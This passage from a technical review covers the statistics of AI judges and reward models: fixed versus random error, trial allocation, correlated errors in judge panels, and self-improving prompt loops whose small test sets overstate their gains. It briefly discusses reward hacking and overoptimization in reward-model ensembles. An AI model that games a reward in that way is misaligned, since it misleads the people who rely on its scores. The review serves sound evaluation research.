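Fixed error stays the same throughout, yet the "bias" falls for pair X and rises for pair Y. Buvanesh and colleagues give this explanation for why bias fell and then levelled off in their results. The level it approaches is roughly the share of pairs that the judge would still misrank after unlimited trials. Ties count as misrankings, so a judge that gave every solution a 10 would have a bias of 1 even though its ratings favoured none of them.

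After 20 rounds of SCORPIO, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and the problems. Between rounds 10 and 20, the bias changed by at most 8%, while the variance fell by 19% to 28%. The researchers fitted the variance with a curve of the form a + b/√M, where M is the number of rounds. By extending the curve, they estimated that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the error after unlimited rounds.

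That percentage is less striking than it sounds, because with unlimited independent rounds bias makes up all of the remaining error, whether the judge misranks half of the pairs or one in a thousand. The averages settle, p becomes 0 or 1 for every pair whose averages differ, and the variance term vanishes. Bias itself stopped falling while a large error remained, which is better evidence that repetition had stopped helping.

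### Where to spend a fixed number of trials

SCORPIO gives every answer the same number of ratings. When each rating takes a lot of resources, this wastes many of them on answers that are clearly not the best.

The best way to divide trials among answers depends on the goal. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, want accurate estimates for all answers, so they give each answer trials in proportion to its noise variance. On a public set of rated answers, their method needed almost half as many trials as the closest practical alternative for the same worst-case error. A selector who needs only the best answer should divide the trials differently, because this rule would give many trials to a terrible answer with erratic grades.

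Finding the best of several options, or "arms", by repeated noisy tests is called best-arm identification. Most of the difficulty comes from options nearly as good as the best. A common measure of difficulty, H₁, adds up 1/gap² over all the other options, where the gap is how far an option's true score is below the best option's. An option one point behind adds 1 to H₁, while an option a tenth of a point behind adds 100.

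Successive halving, which Karnin and colleagues proposed in 2013, concentrates trials on the contenders. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) gives a version that divides the budget equally among rounds and discards the worse half after each one. With 16 answers and 128 trials, each round gets 32:

1. Grade all 16 answers twice and keep the 8 with the highest averages.
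2. Grade those 8 four more times each and keep the best 4, averaging all their grades so far.
3. Grade those 4 eight more times each and keep the best 2.
4. Grade those 2 sixteen more times each and return the one with the higher average.

The finalists end up with 30 grades each instead of the 8 that equal repetition would give them. If the trial noise has variance 2 and the finalists' long-run averages differ by 0.5, averaging 8 grades each puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time, and averaging 30 does so 9% of the time. The best answer may be eliminated early, although it drops out in the first round only if it finishes in the bottom half.

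Jaśkowski and Kotłowski (2008), in *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments*, compared equal repetition with a similar tournament and with a rule that retests one candidate at a time. The rule favours candidates that are close to the leader or have rarely been tested. In simulations with up to 4,096 candidates and 8,192 trials, equal repetition did poorly even under moderate noise. One of the adaptive rules performed nearly as well as a benchmark that was given the distributions of quality and noise.

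The Successive Rejects algorithm drops one option at a time, so the only choice left is when to drop each one. Khair and Komiyama (2026), in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, derive a schedule that saves more trials for the end. With four options and 100 trials, it drops the first option once every option has had 9 trials, the second once those remaining have had 14, and the third once the last two have had 37. The original schedule drops them after about 16, 21 and 31. In the worst case and with large budgets, errors under the new schedule fall at no less than 11/12 of the best possible rate. In one case in their experiments, however, dropping options so early did harm.

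The evidence from AI judges doesn't always favour concentrating on contenders. SCORPIO outperformed V₁, which repeatedly pairs solutions with similar ratings, on mathematics and puzzles. Even with groups of two, random pairing reduced the variance of the ranking faster than V₁ did. When a judge compares two solutions directly, its verdicts are less consistent if the solutions are closely matched. Successive halving with separate grades avoids this problem because an answer's grade doesn't depend on how close its rivals are.

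Adaptive testing also biases the average grades. An answer with unlucky early grades is dropped, so no later grades correct its average. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that under successive halving each option's average grade is too low in expectation. Anyone who wants to know the winner's long-run grade should therefore estimate it using only new grades collected after the choice.

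### Why fixed error defeats the guarantee

Successive halving and Successive Rejects guarantee that the probability of returning the wrong option falls exponentially as the budget grows. The proof for Successive Rejects assumes independent trials and a single option with the highest mean. For an AI judge, the mean of an answer's grades is R + B, so the algorithm finds the answer with the highest R + B.

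Suppose one answer has a true reward of 7 and no fixed error, and another has a true reward of 6 and a fixed error of +2. Their grades average 7 and 8, so the probability that the algorithm returns the worse answer approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of trials grows. The algorithm's guarantee still holds, but it applies to finding the answer with the highest average grade, not the highest true reward.

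In the earlier example with 16 answers, fixed error also limits how much a better allocation of trials can gain. Equal repetition with 128 trials gives a true reward of 1.33, and knowing every R + B exactly would give 1.44, so no other allocation can add more than 0.11. If the trial noise had variance 32 instead of 2, equal repetition would give 0.75, and a better allocation could add much more.

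Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*. In their setting, a company uses a judge to compare several designs for a customer-service system. If the judge's error can differ between designs in unknown ways, then for any method that relies on the judge alone, there are two possible situations with identical judge scores but different best designs. In at least one of them, the method chooses wrongly at least half the time, however many scores it collects. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that judges usually pick the wrong design. In a simulation from another version of the paper (2026), the judge overrated the wrong designs, and selecting by its scores alone never found the best one.

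Ao and colleagues therefore add human reviews of some of the cases. For each design, they average the judge's scores and correct the result by the average difference between the human and judge scores on the reviewed cases. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 replies from one design an average of 0.80, and humans score a random 100 of them 0.15 lower on average than the judge did. The corrected estimate is 0.65.

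Reviewers can concentrate on doubtful cases because the method divides each observed difference by the case's probability of being reviewed. A case with a 10% chance of review therefore counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be reviewed. Without this weighting, the average would misrepresent the other cases. Every case needs some chance of review, because the judge could be wrong in the cases that nobody checks.

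## Combining several judges or reward models

Human reviewers can correct a judge because their errors differ from the judge's. A second judge can also correct some of the first judge's errors if its fixed errors are different, whereas rerunning the first judge would repeat the same fixed errors.

### What a second judge reveals

A judge that overrates confident prose might give an answer an average grade of 9 when its true reward is 7. A second judge without this bias would give it an average of 7. The 2-point gap shows that at least one judge has a fixed error, but not which one. If the second judge had the same bias, both would average 9, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

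Across a set of answers, the first judge's scores are R + B₁ + e₁ and the second's are R + B₂ + e₂. If the errors B₁, B₂, e₁ and e₂ are independent of one another and of R, the two judges' scores have only R in common, so their covariance equals the variance of R. Repeated scores from the first judge alone give only the variance of R + B₁. Subtracting the variance of R leaves the variance of B₁.

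If both judges' fixed errors include a shared part C, independent of R, the covariance of their scores is the variance of R plus the variance of C. A covariance of 1.0 could then mean that R has variance 1.0 and the judges share no error, or that R has variance 0.6 and the shared error has variance 0.4. The scores can look the same in both cases. With very many such judges, the average score would need no correction in the first case, but in the second the selector should multiply it by 0.6.

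Adding judges doesn't make it possible to separate an answer's true reward from an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Adding any amount to an answer's true reward and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores, and all the disagreements between judges, unchanged.

### Averaging judges whose errors are correlated

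Averaging still reduces the errors that judges don't share. Suppose each of K judges has error variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average error then has variance

v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

If K judges have errors with variance v, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is ρv + (1 − ρ)v/K. This is the sum of K variances of v and K(K − 1) covariances of ρv, divided by K². With v = 1, ρ = 0.4 and K = 10, the variance is 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46. Adding more judges shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below 0.4.

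The next table shows what this means for choosing the best of 16 answers by average score, if true rewards are normal with variance 1 and the errors are normal too.

| Judges | Error variance, ρ = 0 | Winner's true reward | Error variance, ρ = 0.4 | Winner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 0.70 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.68 | 0.46 | 1.46 |
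| No limit | 0 | 1.77 | 0.40 | 1.49 |

With a correlation of 0.4, five judges already provide three quarters of the gain that an unlimited number would.

Researchers often convert the correlation into an effective number of judges, K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ], which is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance. In this example, ten judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ = 2.5 however many judges are added.

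Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share. If ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.9 in the panel of ten, the expected variance among the judges' scores for an answer falls from 0.54 to 0.09, but the variance of their average error rises from 0.46 to 0.91, so the panel agrees more and is less accurate. For the same reason, a rule that penalizes answers on which reward models disagree can't catch the errors those models share.

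### How much judges differ

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, compared the variation within one judge to the variation between judges. GPT-4o mini graded the same outputs ten times on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of an output's ten grades averaged between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the criterion. When GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 graded the same outputs, the standard deviation between the three judges averaged between 0.100 and 0.221. The variance between judges was 5 to 17 times the variance across GPT-4o mini's repeated grades. But GPT-4o mini ran at temperature zero, which keeps its own variation low.

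The judges differed in leniency and also ranked the outputs differently. The average rank correlation between judges ranged from 0.43 to 0.68. When grading whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o mini rejected causal links that the source didn't state explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. Averaging their scores compromises between the two standards, and the developer still has to decide which one is right.

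### Rotating judges across a benchmark

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, study benchmarks, where the candidates are language models and each model's score is an average over many questions. They treat each grade as the sum of five parts: the model's average under the whole panel, an effect of the question, an effect of the particular answer, an offset for the judge, and a remainder. Suppose a model answers n questions m times each, and K judges from a panel of P grade every answer. The variance of the model's benchmark score is then

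σ²(question)/n + σ²(answer)/(nm) + σ²(remainder)/(nmK) + [σ²(judge)/K] × (P − K)/(P − 1)

Adding questions reduces the first three terms, but only adding judges reduces the last, the judge term. Zhu and colleagues had five models grade one another and themselves on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. With one judge and one answer per question, the judge term made up more than 94% of the variance. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it was the judge, but the full panel ranked it last.

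CyclicJudge shuffles the questions and assigns judges in a fixed rotation, so each judge grades an equal share of every model's answers and the judges' offsets cancel. With five judges and five judge calls per question, a model writes five answers and each goes to a different judge. On MT-Bench, this reduced the variance by 27% to 40% compared with picking a judge at random for each answer.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated how often each plan put a different model in first place than the full panel did, again with five judge calls per question:

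| Plan | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge grades everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges grade one answer | 27% |
| CyclicJudge | 20% |

The budget includes only judge calls. CyclicJudge also needs five answers per question, rather than the one needed when all five judges grade the same answer, so it saves less when answers take a lot of computation to generate. On a second benchmark, which simulates mental-health conversations, every plan with several judges always picked the same top model as the full panel.

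Rotating judges doesn't suit a choice between answers to a single question. If a different judge graded each answer, the answer with the most lenient judge would have an unfair advantage, so every judge should grade every answer.

CyclicJudge also can't detect an error that the whole panel shares, because it defines each judge's bias relative to the panel's mean. If all five judges started overrating long answers by one point, the panel's mean for those answers would be one point too high, but none of the measured offsets would change. The comparison in the table has the same limit because it counts the panel's ranking as correct. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave calibration against human or expert ratings to other work.

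### How much error current judges share

Measuring shared error requires questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. He compared their verdicts with the majority opinion of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

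When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Some pairs are ambiguous, so the human majority isn't always a reliable standard. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

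Combining models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because their errors are still correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

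Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On the same pairs, a panel of five small open models, each with two different prompts, was equivalent to 3.75 independent judges.

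The small models' majority vote was nevertheless right on only 60.3% of the pairs, counting ties as wrong, compared with 93.3% for the three stronger judges. The effective number measures only how much averaging reduces the error of a typical member, so a panel of poor judges can have a high one. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six strong ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested, at 71.3%.

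### Estimating error rates without correct answers

If some judges are more accurate than others, a selector should give them more weight. Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate accuracy without correct answers in 1979, for conflicting entries in medical records. When each judge marks answers as right or wrong, it works as follows:

1. For each answer, use the share of judges who approve it as a first estimate of the probability that it is right.
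2. Use these probabilities to estimate how often each judge approves right answers and wrong ones, and what share of all answers is right.
3. Recalculate each answer's probability with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to judges with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know whether an answer is right, one judge's verdict gives no further information about another's. With three judges, we can see how agreement then reveals accuracy. Let a be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, then for any two judges

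2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = a₁a₂

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and the first judge's accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%. The other two are 80% and 70% accurate. Two judges would give only one equation for two unknowns. Even with three, we must assume that the judges are better than chance, because replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p would produce the same agreement rates.

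Shared errors can make this calculation badly wrong. Suppose judge 1 is 90% accurate, while judges 2 and 3 are 70% accurate and always give the same verdict. Judge 1 agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The same equations then give an accuracy of 100% for judges 2 and 3 and only 66% for judge 1.

Real judges rarely copy one another so completely, but an answer that misleads one often misleads others. In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's method lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the main task. On three other tasks, it changed accuracy by −0.1 to +0.8 points relative to a majority vote.

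### Selecting answers with weak verifiers

A related method has worked better for selecting answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, which combines up to 33 open judges and reward models, or "verifiers". Weaver converts their scores to right-or-wrong verdicts, discards verifiers that seem uninformative and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it assumes conditional independence. It needs labelled answers for 1% of the questions, about five to ten, to estimate how often answers are right. It returns the answer with the highest estimated probability of being right.

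Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions:

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver's lead over the ten reward models comes partly from better weights and partly from the other verifiers it used. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave Weaver and plain averaging the same verifiers, Weaver scored 2.4 to 10.1 points higher.

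Weaver probably gained more than Kohli's panel because its verifiers were less alike. Their success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, while the error rates of Kohli's judges all lay between 28% and 36%. Weighting helps when some judges are much better than others, but it can't remove an error that all of them make. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less than the one before, and attributed this partly to shared biases on hard questions.

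### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models can also share errors, which limits how well combining them prevents overoptimization, in which a model's score keeps rising while its true reward falls. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and combined them cautiously, for example by using the lowest score that any of them gave an answer. This protects against an error that only some members make, but not against one that they all make. If every member adds 2 points for confident prose, the lowest score includes those 2 points.

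*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested ensembles of reward models, both for training language models and for choosing among finished answers. In some ensembles, the members were pretrained separately. In others, they differed only in the random seed used for the final training on human preferences. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles did best. But even these still rewarded some bad answers, because all their members made similar errors.

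Much of the later work tries to make ensembles use less compute or make their members more varied. According to an overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), some designs attach several scoring layers to one shared network, while others average the weights of separately trained reward models into a single model. In one comparison, giving each member its own small set of added weights worked better against reward hacking than giving it only its own scoring layer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it without additional information about unfamiliar answers.

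Hossain and colleagues' results also suggest that a second judge adds little to a panel if it differs from the first only in its random seed. They trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different seeds, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a panel raised the panel's effective number of judges by only 0.11.

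### What a small set of trusted labels adds

Trusted labels can distinguish the two explanations in the earlier example that the scores alone could not. Either R has variance 1.0 and the judges share no error, or R has variance 0.6 and the shared error has variance 0.4. With very many judges, true reward rises by 1.0 for each extra point of average score in the first case, and by 0.6 in the second. A hundred answers with exact labels are enough to estimate the slope of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.05, which would rule out 1.0.

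This slope is the shrinkage factor, so the selector can use the labels to estimate how good the winner is likely to be. The labels change which answer wins only if they also show that the judges overrate some kinds of answer more than others.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) used about 1,500 labelled mathematics problems to estimate how often a reward model approves wrong answers (f) and rejects right ones (g). During training, they replaced each verdict, 1 or 0, with (verdict − f)/(1 − f − g). For one reward model, f was 0.02 and g was 0.392, so an approval became 1.67 and a rejection −0.03. In the best case, this raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. The correction restores the strength of the training signal, but it applies the same formula to every answer, so best-of-N would choose the same answer with or without it.

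Hossain and colleagues tested whether about 100 labels could help choose between a majority vote and three other ways of using a panel's votes. In their strictest test, the gain in precision was 0.12 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. On eight sets of fact-checking questions, the procedure chose the majority vote every time. A strong judge that is right 92% of the time also makes only about eight errors on 100 questions, too few to measure precisely how many it shares with another judge.

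Errors in the labels can also make judges appear to share errors. If a label is 1 point too low, every judge appears 1 point too generous on that answer. Afrin and Shihab show that independent label noise with variance 0.3 adds exactly 0.3 to the apparent shared error, even if the judges share none. A second, independent set of labels solves this. The selector measures one judge's errors against the first set and another judge's against the second, and the covariance between the two contains no label noise. This works only if the two sets of labels don't share errors, so Afrin and Shihab suggest combining sources that work differently, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge, instead of two closely related language models.

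The labels must also cover the answers most likely to be selected, because a random sample can miss rare errors in a panel's scores, just as it can with a single reward model. If all the judges greatly overrate 1 answer in 500, a random sample of 100 labelled answers has an 82% chance of missing them all. Labelling some of the panel's top-ranked answers would expose this error much sooner than labelling more answers at random.

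## Keeping a change to an AI system only if it scores better

A test with known answers avoids a judge's biases, but a short test can still misrank candidates because its questions may happen to suit one of them. AI systems that try to improve themselves take this risk each time they propose a change to their own instructions, tools or code, score it on a small test, and keep it if the score goes up.

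### A model that rewrites its own instructions

Hu and Tang studied a simple case in which a language model edits the instruction it follows. Most of their runs used small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Each round has three steps:

1. The model reads its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions.
2. It answers the questions in a test set with each new version. It has already answered them with the current one.
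3. The highest-scoring rewrite replaces the current instruction if it got more questions right. Otherwise nothing changes.

Keeping a change only if it scores better is called greedy acceptance. A run lasts about 20 rounds. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). The starting instructions were single sentences such as "Classify the question." In the main study, each test set had 16, 64 or 256 questions and stayed the same throughout a run, as in most such systems. Hu and Tang measured the true quality of the instructions on another 600 questions that the loop never used.

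A candidate's true reward here is its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The model answers without random sampling, so asking it the same 16 questions again gives almost the same score. The error from which questions happened to be chosen therefore stays fixed until the loop uses new ones.

### The current version's luck

Let Δ be a rewrite's true gain over the current version. For a fresh test set, Hu and Tang assume that

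measured gain = Δ + c + η

Here η is the rewrite's own error, and c is an error that all four rewrites share because each is compared with the same current version. If the current version happens to do badly on these questions, all four rewrites look better than they are.

The answers to individual questions show how large both errors are. Suppose a rewrite and the current version are about equally accurate, but on 16% of questions only one of them is right. The difference between them on one question is +1, −1 or 0, with a variance of 0.16. Averaged over 16 questions, the variance is 0.16/16 = 0.01, so the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. With 256 questions, it is 2.5 points.

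Subtracting one rewrite's score from another's cancels out the current version, much as subtracting two scores of the same answer leaves only noise. Suppose the two rewrites also differ on 16% of questions. Each rewrite's own error then contributes half of the variance in their difference, or 0.08. The other 0.08 of the variance in each rewrite's comparison with the current version comes from the error they share. In Hu and Tang's runs, a rewrite's own error made up 44% to 60% of the total.

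This calculation gives the error in a measured gain only if the test set is fresh. If the loop chose its current version using the same questions, luck has probably raised that version's score on them, and we can't tell from its answers by how much.

### How large a gain should count

Suppose the true gains of rewrites are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation e. After normal shrinkage, which pulls each measured gain toward μ, a rewrite's expected true gain is positive only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². The best rule for a single round therefore accepts the highest-scoring rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds this threshold. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average rewrite neither helps nor harms.

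Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation s of 3 points, so that about a quarter of them are improvements. On a 16-question test, where the standard error e is 10 points, a rewrite's expected true gain is positive only if its measured gain exceeds 2 × 100/9, or about 22 points. A rewrite that gets two more questions right on this test has a measured gain of 12.5 points but an expected true gain of −0.8. With 256 questions, e is 2.5 points and the threshold falls to 2 × 6.25/9, or about 1.4 points.

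Under both thresholds, a rewrite must get at least four more questions right than the current version. Four questions is a quarter of the shorter test but less than 2% of the longer one. The number is the same for both tests because e² is inversely proportional to the number of questions on the test.

Because of the shared error, a gain is less convincing when every rewrite makes it. Suppose half the error variance in the 16-question example is shared. If one rewrite gains 25 points and the other three average zero, its expected true gain is 1.1 points. If all four gain 25 points, each has an expected true gain of −1.1 points, because the current version probably scored low by chance on these questions.

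Greedy acceptance can steadily make a system worse when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose every rewrite is 2 points worse than the current version, and the loop draws 16 fresh questions each round. With independent errors, the loop would accept a rewrite in 89% of rounds and record a gain each time it did, while actually losing an average of about 1.8 points per round.

### What the loops gained and what they reported

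In exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and rewrites lowered the score by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points. These figures changed little when a stronger model wrote the rewrites.

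They also tested how well their noise model predicts the overstatement, which is the measured gain minus the gain on the held-out questions. They took μ and s from separate pilot runs and tested the predictions on changes that loops accepted in the first round, when the test set had not yet been reused.

| Questions in the test set | Predicted overstatement (points) | Observed overstatement (points) |
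|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The predictions were much less accurate for individual settings. With 16 questions, the predicted overstatement for the smaller model was 5.9 points on TREC and 7.0 on Banking77, while the actual overstatements were 1.9 and 12.9. These figures are averages over only four to six accepted changes each. Hu and Tang made this comparison after the main study, so it was not one of their pre-registered tests.

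The researchers wrote down five hypotheses before the first run of the main study. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each rule and test size.

| Pre-registered comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| True gain with 256 questions instead of 16 | 10.5 and 6.4 points higher on TREC; no clear difference on GSM8K |
| Inflation of the final score with 256 questions instead of 16 | About 15 points lower in three settings; 10.5 lower on Banking77, just short of significance |
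| Loss from greedy acceptance with 16 questions on Banking77 | No clear loss (−0.6 points) |
| Calibrated Bayes rule against greedy acceptance, 16 questions | 2.1 points worse (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1) |
| Select-then-confirm against greedy acceptance, 16 questions | 1.6 points worse, not significant |

Inflation here is the final instruction's score on the test set minus its accuracy on the 600 held-out questions. Under greedy acceptance, inflation was 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 questions and 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On Banking77, the score on the 16-question test rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy hardly changed.

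The same problem occurred with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, that started from a competent instruction. In eight runs on each dataset, 16-question tests showed average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the first results, so they treat the combined analysis as exploratory.

### Two prompt optimizers

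Hu and Tang also tested two published programs that search for better instructions. GEPA writes new instructions by having a language model examine failures. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions at the start and searches among them. Both reuse a validation set throughout the search and return the instruction that scores best on it.

| Program and task | Validation questions | Measured gain (points) | True gain (points) |
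|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

More validation questions made GEPA's measured gain more accurate but didn't raise its true gain. The GEPA runs in the table were allowed the same total number of evaluations, so a smaller validation set left far more of them for search. GEPA examined failures about 40 times per run with 16 questions, but only three to five times with 256. MIPROv2 searched almost the same instructions with either set, so the larger set helped it choose better on TREC, though it required sixteen times as many evaluations.

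Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the noise model predicted, partly because GEPA had already used the same validation questions to decide which instructions to build on. These figures concern the scores GEPA uses to select instructions, so they don't contradict its published results, which come from separate test sets.

The same optimistic bias can occur without a loop. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measures it when a developer picks the best of N prompts on a small test set.

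### Reusing the same questions

A current version that scored well by luck is hard to replace. Suppose its true accuracy is 60%, but it answers 12 of the 16 test questions correctly, or 75%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% would score 65% on average if it didn't share this luck, so it would usually fail to beat 75%. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It can block harmful rewrites as well as good ones.

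Some of the results fit this explanation. With 16 questions, the measured gains of changes accepted in later rounds, against an already selected version, were too high by 5.2 points on average. The model would predict 9.7 points on a fresh test set. This analysis was also done after the main study.

It is less clear that lock-in does much harm. In some of the exploratory runs, the share of rewrites that scored above the current version fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that did better on the held-out questions fell less, from 50% to 16%, but most of these late improvements were too small to distinguish from zero. The share that did better on those questions by more than 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%, about as steeply as the share with higher scores.

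Drawing fresh questions every round would stop a lucky score from helping the current version in later rounds. Hu and Tang compared fresh and reused questions in one exploratory setting, TREC with 64 questions, with three runs of each. The runs with fresh questions accepted 33 changes, 39% of them harmful, and the runs with reused questions accepted 16, 25% of them harmful. The final gain was 14.4 points with fresh questions and 21.3 with reused ones.

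The model predicts this if most rewrites are harmful, because greedy acceptance could accept a harmful rewrite that scores better by chance in every round. But the experiment was small, and the runs with fresh questions also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. The experiment tested fresh questions only with greedy acceptance, so it doesn't show how well they would work with a stricter rule.

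### Why stricter rules did not help over whole runs

The calibrated Bayes rule in the main study used the shared-error version of the threshold, with μ and s taken from pilot runs, and also required a positive measured gain. Select-then-confirm chose the rewrite that scored best on one half of the test set and accepted it only if it also beat the current version on the other half.

The Bayes rule did help when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average Bayes decision raised it by 0.28. This was mainly because the Bayes rule accepted changes less often, in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

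Over whole runs with 16 reused questions, the greedy rule already accepted changes much less often, in 69 of 640 rounds (11%), so a stricter rule had fewer bad decisions to prevent. Lock-in may explain some of this lower rate, though the two experiments also used different sets of rewrites.

Strict rules can also reject large early improvements. On TREC, final scores under a conventional significance test with 16 questions were 7.4 and 12.3 points below those under greedy acceptance for the two models. Select-then-confirm used only eight questions to choose a change and eight to confirm it, so both steps were noisier. Its final score on TREC was 6.4 points below that of greedy acceptance for the larger model.

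The Bayes rule's assumptions were also partly wrong. Its formula is for a fresh test set, and it covers only the current round, so it leaves out how an accepted change affects later rewrites. On GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run, the rule ended 5.7 points below greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang also found that their pilot calculation had subtracted too much noise when estimating s, which would make the rule too strict.

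The experiments can't show how much each of these problems contributed. But a large average benefit from this Bayes rule is unlikely in the settings tested, because the upper end of the 95% interval for its effect is only 0.1 points above zero.

### Betting on each disagreement

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares a self-improving loop to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever looks significant. It proposes a test that limits the chance of accepting a useless change, even if the loop checks the result after every question.

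PACE uses only the questions on which one version is right and the other is wrong. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, on each of these questions, bets half of its current wealth on the new version. If the new version is right, wealth rises by half, and otherwise it falls by half. PACE accepts the change if wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins, since 1.5⁷ is 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

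If the new version is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so expected wealth never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The loop can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which saves evaluations.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 reused questions. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence that the loop could remove for a large gain. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve accuracy on separate questions. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful sentence. In another experiment, with randomly sampled answers and no large gain available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE made fewer than one.

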